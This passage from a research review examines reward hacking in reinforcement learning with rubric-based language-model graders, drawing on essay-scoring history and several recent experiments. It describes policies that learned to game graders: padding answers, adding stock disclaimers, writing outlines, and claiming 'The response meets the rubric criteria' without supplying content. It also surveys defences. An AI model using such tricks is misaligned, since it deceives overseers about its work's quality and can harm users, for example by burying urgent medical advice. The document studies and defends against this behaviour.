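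*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for errors of this kind. If a measure correlates with the goal at .9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about .99995. These figures don't apply to normally distributed errors, but one can't tell from a correlation alone which kind of error a grader makes.

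Gaming can do more damage than this, because the responses with the largest errors may also be among the worst. Suppose one response in 1,000 now exploits a weakness in the grader, with a quality of −3 and a score of 7, higher than almost any ordinary response. The overall correlation between score and quality falls only from .89 to .86, but the effect on selection can be severe.

| Responses to choose from | Average quality of the winner without the exploit | Chance that at least one response uses the exploit | Average quality of the winner with the exploit |
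|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1% | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 10% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 63% | −0.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | Over 99.9% | −3.00 |

With 1,000 responses to choose from, picking the highest-scoring one is worse than picking one at random. The grader and its agreement with true quality are the same in every row. Quality collapses only if some kind of text earns high scores without being good and the writer makes enough attempts, or knows enough, to find it.

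*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. In its definition of reward hacking, optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The grader in the example meets the first definition, with a correlation of .86. A policy that always used the exploit would meet the second, with a quality of −3 compared with a base average of about 0.

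Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter standard, under which a proxy is safe only if raising its expected value can never lower the true reward. If all possible randomized policies are allowed, a proxy meets this standard only when either it or the true reward is constant. Almost any useful grader fails, so the standard is a poor way to tell good graders from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* sets a more practical standard that developers can hope to meet. Under its assumptions, a theorem in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules out hacking, as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, for a reward corrected with feedback.

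### Candidates and policies

A policy in training is much better placed than an examination candidate to find a grader's weaknesses.

| | Examination candidate | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One or two essays per sitting, plus practice | Several responses per question, over a great many questions |
| Feedback | One final score, often partly human, or instant scores on a practice site | The grader's score for every response |
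| Possible texts | Whatever the candidate can remember and write in the time allowed | Any text, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Human rater | Often one per essay, though fewer in newer tests | Usually none for individual responses |

The policy also keeps what it has learned from one question to the next. Suppose it uses some exploit in one response out of a million at first. Training can't reinforce the exploit until the policy has used it once. After that, if each round of training doubled the exploit's odds, it would appear in about half of responses after 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

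A policy can often discover a trick gradually. E-rater's scores rise slightly with each increase in average word length or paragraph length, so a policy trained on them could move from ordinary essays to heavily padded ones in small steps, each of which would raise the reward. A trick that earned nothing until every part was in place would be much harder to find.

Developers commonly limit this drift with a penalty. The policy then maximises

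average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Always writing one particular text costs *β* × ln(1/P), where *P* is the probability that the starting model would have written it.

Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would score highly with a *reward model*, a grader that learns from human judgments. Their best string scored about 1.9 points above the starting model's average, but the starting model would write it only about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts (a natural log probability of about −1,340). For a model that always wrote this string, the gain in score would exceed the penalty only if *β* were below 1.9/1,340, or about .0014. For a text that the starting model writes once in a million attempts, ln(1/P) is only 13.8, so the same gain would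 exceed the penalty for any *β* below about .14.

The penalty therefore protects well against gibberish that the starting model would hardly ever produce, but much less against padding, flattery or a confident tone, which the starting model already produces fairly often.

A bounded scoring scale doesn't guarantee protection against gaming either. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their "catastrophic" case, in which a policy gains unlimited reward while staying very close to the starting model. But e-rater's maximum score was 6, and nonsense essays could still receive it.

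Cahill and colleagues could reasonably play down the threat from BABEL because no student was likely to write like it in an examination. That defence depended on what students could do and did not correct e-rater's scores, so it does not apply to a trained language model. Such a model can easily use a huge vocabulary, and training can reward it for nonsense even if no person would accept a single sentence.

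A policy may not end up writing like BABEL, because it starts from fluent, mostly sensible text and a different grader might give nonsense a low score. But developers still have to test what the policy does under training, because they can't rely on a candidate's limitations to protect the grader.

Deliberate manipulation of the grader would be a further problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover it because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do it. The paper warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

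### Advantages of rubric graders

The most important advantage rubric graders have over e-rater is that they respond to meaning. This helps explain why repeating an answer lowered its score in Acuity's system, and why GPT-4 rejected nearly all the medical answers that listed several diagnoses.

A grader that responds to meaning rules out the crudest exploits. The remaining ones, such as a stock sentence about being respectful or a confident explanation with a subtle mistake, are likely to look more like good answers. They may do less harm per response than nonsense would, but they are harder for people to spot and closer to what the starting model already writes.

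Unlike e-rater's formula, a rubric can include conditional rules. A developer can instruct a rubric grader to give no credit to an incoherent answer, or no more than half marks to one that ignores the question. Strengths elsewhere then can't make up for the failure, as long as the grader correctly detects when the rule applies.

Combining several graders can help too. Casabianca and colleagues suggest that scores from different AI systems might together cover more of the construct when there are no human ratings, and Majka and El-Mhamdi see combined measures as a possible defence against Goodhart effects. In the selection example, the exploit has a quality of −3 and scores 7. If a second grader scored it at its true quality, the average would be (7 − 3)/2 = 2, below the 2.66 that the best of 100 ordinary responses would typically get from two such graders with independent errors. But if both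 graders had the same weakness, the exploit would still score 7. Graders built from similar models may well share weaknesses, so it is still necessary to check where they fail, however many are combined.

Developers can also change the criteria during training, whereas an examination board can't easily change its scoring rules halfway through a test season because it has to treat candidates consistently. If a developer finds that a policy has started to pad its answers, they can rewrite the rubric, go back to a copy of the policy saved before the problem began, and resume training from there.

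Changing a rubric is easier than retraining a scorer on new human ratings, but evidence of its accuracy from before the change may no longer apply. Casabianca and colleagues want developers who use language models for scoring to document how they prompt them and to keep monitoring agreement with human ratings. For a training reward, developers also need to test the new rubric on the policy's latest responses, since those are what it will score. Developers can only write a criterion against a trick that somebody has noticed, and they are unlikely to notice one if they watch only the rising reward.

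## Experiments that train models against rubric graders

Since 2024, several groups have optimised text to raise the scores a model gives it, and used a separate measure of quality to check whether the text also improved. The optimisation exposes the grader's weaknesses, so researchers don't have to think of them in advance.

### The usual reward

In most of these experiments the grader marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

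reward = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *gᵢ* is the grader's mark. Some rubrics also have negative weights for faults.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) quotes part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7, 9 points for mentioning that the self-ionisation of water absorbs heat, and 4 points for noting that one should report the temperature along with the pH. If these were the only criteria, an answer that omitted only the heat absorption would score (10 + 4)/23, or .61.

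E-rater's score is also a weighted sum, but its ten features are the same for every essay, while a rubric's criteria are specific to one question. As with e-rater, doing well on one criterion can make up for failing another, and a false statement doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers it. For example, the answer about pH could add that water boils at 50 °C at sea level and still score .61.

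*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise largely cancels over a long training run, but a consistent bias towards long answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good does not. The researchers reproduced reward hacking by giving graders known biases.

### Essays revised to please a model

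One early experiment used essays and human raters, so it most closely resembles the essay-scoring studies. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had a model revise 23 real college application essays. One copy of the model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times. Human raters with a background in the humanities then scored every version on the same rubric, with three raters per version.

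When GPT-3.5 both wrote and graded the revisions, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two kinds of score kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later fell. GPT-4 also scored its own revisions too generously, but the human scores rose in the later rounds as well.

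In one published example, GPT-3.5 changed a few words in an essay about leading a school choral speaking team and added two sentences that restated its moral. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

However, the inflation depended on the shared conversation. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also stopped being statistically significant when the writing and scoring copies saw different numbers of earlier drafts. In reinforcement learning, the grader usually sees each response on its own, so this cause of inflation would be absent. But reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters over hundreds of steps, which optimizes against the grader far more than five revisions do.

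### A weaker and a stronger training grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. In each subject they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, and kept everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses on the same criteria, but the researchers did not use its scores for training.

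Before training, the weaker grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. The stronger grader agreed on 92.1% in both.

A grader with 83% agreement can still give many undeserved credits. In medicine, the weaker grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On another sample of questions, the panel found that the untrained model met only about 29% of the criteria by weight. If that figure applies here, the grader credited 29 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 32.5% of criteria, and nearly a third of those credits were wrong. By the same calculation, about a sixth of the stronger grader's credits were wrong.

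To see what training was reinforcing, the researchers compared responses to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
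|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, the panel rejected most of the new credits. The researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but the share of credits it rejected again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

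These percentages cover only new credits. Some criteria pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next only because the policy words its answer differently. Such chance changes make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows, which may explain part of the rise.

The policy improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with the weaker grader rose from .25 to about .38 by step 250, then fell to .36 by step 450, while the training grader's own score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, similarly rose from .214 to .293 by step 200 and fell to .277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these figures is 19%. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score reached .319 and stayed close to that level.

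The panel is made of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, about the same as the panel members. So when the two disagreed, the panel may have been wrong, and some of the 15 to 28% of credits it rejected may have been deserved. The experts had judged answers by older GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, so the comparison doesn't test whether tricks learned in training would fool the panel.

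### Three kinds of grader error

Across the four main runs, the training graders gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and described why the training grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into categories.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader counted a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it, even though the grading instructions explicitly required every part to be present. For example, if a criterion asks an answer to recommend stopping a drug and calling a doctor, the grader might give credit for recommending the call alone.

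In another 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had not stated. It might infer a warning from the general tone, or accept a recommendation without the reason that the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched the criterion imprecisely, for example by accepting a related concept or any discussion of the right topic in place of a specific claim. In all three types of error, the grader rewarded an answer for coming close to the required content.

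The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading against a rubric. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 explained every case and was also on the panel, so its own tendencies may have made the graders' errors look more alike than they were.

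### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out important qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model they had trained on the stronger grader's scores. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but when they compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%.

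They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including desired content. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way the answer might be wrong, rambling or overconfident. In Messick's terms, such a rubric underrepresents the construct.

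Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a model met more of the inclusion criteria on a given question, its answer tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not rise. The extra errors, any of which a patient could act on, seem to come mainly from making more claims.

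In the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it somewhat favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The overall rating also dropped much less on HealthBench's questions, from 4.64 to 4.41.

Overall quality fell less after training with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

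### More coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a steep decline on medical questions and attributes it mainly to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and scored its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for instance by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

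Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before it advised calling 911.

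When the reward is a weighted sum of rubric criteria, a model that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. For example, a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink fluids earn the same reward if they have equal weight, but the decision requires medical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong.

Before any training, the researchers looked for this incentive using edits like those in the essay-scoring studies. They edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The table also shows two rewards that group the criteria, one that keeps their original wording and one, *ProRubric*, that rewrites them.

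| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase adds no content, so changes of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice therefore barely lowered the score, and naming an item raised it by more than the deletion lowered it. Adding correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the score much more, by 22.7 points. The reward thus gave the policy a strong incentive to write long answers, even if everything in them was true.

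The researchers chose edits that resembled the behaviour of trained models, so this was not a blind prediction. But it required far fewer resources than a training run, and a developer could do the same with any new rubric.

### Grouping the criteria

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and rewards a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight, including a reminder to drink fluids. Under the usual sum, the reminder adds 1/6 of the reward, whatever else the answer does. If the developer divides the criteria into two groups of three, the reminder adds nothing unless the answer also meets the other two criteria in its group, in which case it adds 1/2.

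When the criteria are independent, the expected value of meeting criterion *i* is

value of criterion *i* = (its group's share of the total weight) × (probability of meeting all the others in the group)

If the model meets each of the other two half the time, the reminder is worth 1/2 × .5 × .5 = .125 on average. If it meets each only a tenth of the time, the reminder is worth .005, so the model gains little from collecting easy points in a group where it usually fails.

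ProRubric uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the training.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
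| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights for important and useless criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, added appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
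| One overall score from the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, added appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the points lost with the weighted sum (8.9 of 28.1). ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, and asking the grader for one overall score recovered the same amount to within a tenth of a point. All of these models remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds the groups together, so a long answer can still make up for failing one group by completing another.

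The paper argues that only changing how criteria are combined restores appropriateness while the model is still learning, but its own results don't fully support this. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did. That criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so the test favoured it. Still, the result fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important qualities. Using the extra criterion and grouping together worked better than using either alone.

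Grader error probably also contributed. When the main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked one of the physicians' criteria as failed, a grader from the same family as the training grader passed it 27.5% of the time for the untrained model and 44 to 46% of the time after training.

The paper also rules out length as the cause, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong penalty for drift brought length close to normal and restored most of the appropriateness, but it also removed most of the gain in coverage. Because the penalty limited every change to the policy, this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

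Training the model to copy published sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric, worked better than any of these rewards. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench coverage score was 35.1. Choosing the best of six answers leaves little room to exploit a grader's flaws, so the rubric scores may have been a good guide here even though they failed as a reward for 300 steps of reinforcement learning. However, imitation lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5.

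### Better writing, and judges that disagree

Training on the weighted sum did not make answers worse in every subject. The researchers also trained models for writing, dialogue and science, then had two language models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
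|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, the trained model won almost every decided comparison. Its score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, a general writing benchmark, and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative-writing benchmark. Appropriateness, which the researchers measured here with four general criteria, increased by 16 points. They don't know why, but they suggest that the writing model may have worked its additional material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

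Both judges also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. These results count against the claim that a policy trained on a rubric grader must end up gaming it. A weighted sum seems to do the most harm when one decision matters far more than the rest, as in an emergency.

The writing result depends entirely on model judges and would be more convincing with human readers. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with college essays, people saw much less improvement than the model did, especially in depth and style. That experiment used older models and no training, so it doesn't refute the newer result.

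In science, the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but contained more unnecessary material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently weighted the completeness more heavily than the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Without human ratings, we can't tell which judge is closer to what readers want.

The evidence of harm is stronger in medicine, where both judges preferred the untrained model and scoring by the physicians' criteria also favored it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied those criteria, so the researchers also checked it against physicians' verdicts. On a measure with a maximum of 1, it scored .62 and the average physician scored .65. It was less reliable on complex responses, scoring .45 to the average physician's .57.

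The size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 19.3 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) under GPT-5.6-luna, and by 8.2 points under the model from the training grader's family. All three judges rated the medical answers less appropriate after training, but the exact figure of 26.0 is less certain.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues described a much cruder trick. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger one that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science questions, using Qwen3-32B as the training grader.

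The policy increasingly wrote that its answers were correct and complete without supplying the content. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it described a derivation without giving one. It also wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave .648 to another model's answer that contained formulas.

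After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, instructing it not to reward bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. This lowered the average score over all answers from .830 to .404.

A grader that responds to meaning can therefore still accept a description of an answer instead of the answer, but the same grader caught most of these cases once its instructions mentioned the trick. Checking the quotations afterwards lowered the average only from .422 to .404.

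The trick may have come from the imitation stage. The larger model's answers could have contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and reinforcement learning could have then strengthened the claims because they were easier to produce. When the larger model instead guided the small model word by word on the small model's own answers, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers after reinforcement learning. Regrading lowered their average score only from .894 to .889.

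The problem persisted when the instruction to maximise the score was removed from the larger model's prompt, and the policy learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and received 30 points out of 30. A simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from .677 to .362. The rule could flag legitimate advice, so not every flagged answer was necessarily an exploit.

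These claims also weakened the training signal. By step 600, the grader gave full rubric marks to all eight answers to the same question in 41.2% of cases. In those cases, the rubric score did not distinguish a real derivation from a claim to have written one.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a trick satisfies the same criterion on every question, training reinforces it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by randomly leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step. They graded all responses to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable.

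The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the models' answers on separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model.

| Subject | Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
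| Science | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

When all the criteria were used, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers rose to 72%. The science score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late answers in both subjects were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

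Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science model still fell 16 points from its peak when it trained on about half of the criteria. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse average late in training than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

Some rubrics state nearly the same requirement twice. If a developer drops each criterion with probability one half, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time. This worked better in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

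### Stopping in time

Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have helped more than dropout did. The science model trained on all criteria peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training grader's score keeps rising and regular checks by a stronger grader are expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no other grader. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

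gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. The untrained medical model had much to learn in this way, since it met 75% of the criteria by weight with the rubric and only 25% without it.

During training, the gap closely followed the reference panel's score, with correlations between .91 and .97. With the weaker grader, the gap stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising. In all four main runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap is a promising warning sign, but it can only show when the policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. It cannot show that the rubric leaves out conciseness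 or accuracy, because the comparison uses answers written to satisfy that rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for missing criteria before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of invited attack that ETS made on e-rater in 2001. One language model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer received the full reward until the revision added the city's location.

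The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on them also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But seven rounds of attack are very few compared with the thousands of responses a policy tries in training, and the method repairs only the rubric, not the grader. If the training grader counts a criterion as met when a response satisfies only half of it, or accepts a response's claim to be correct as proof, a more detailed rubric may just give it more criteria to misjudge.
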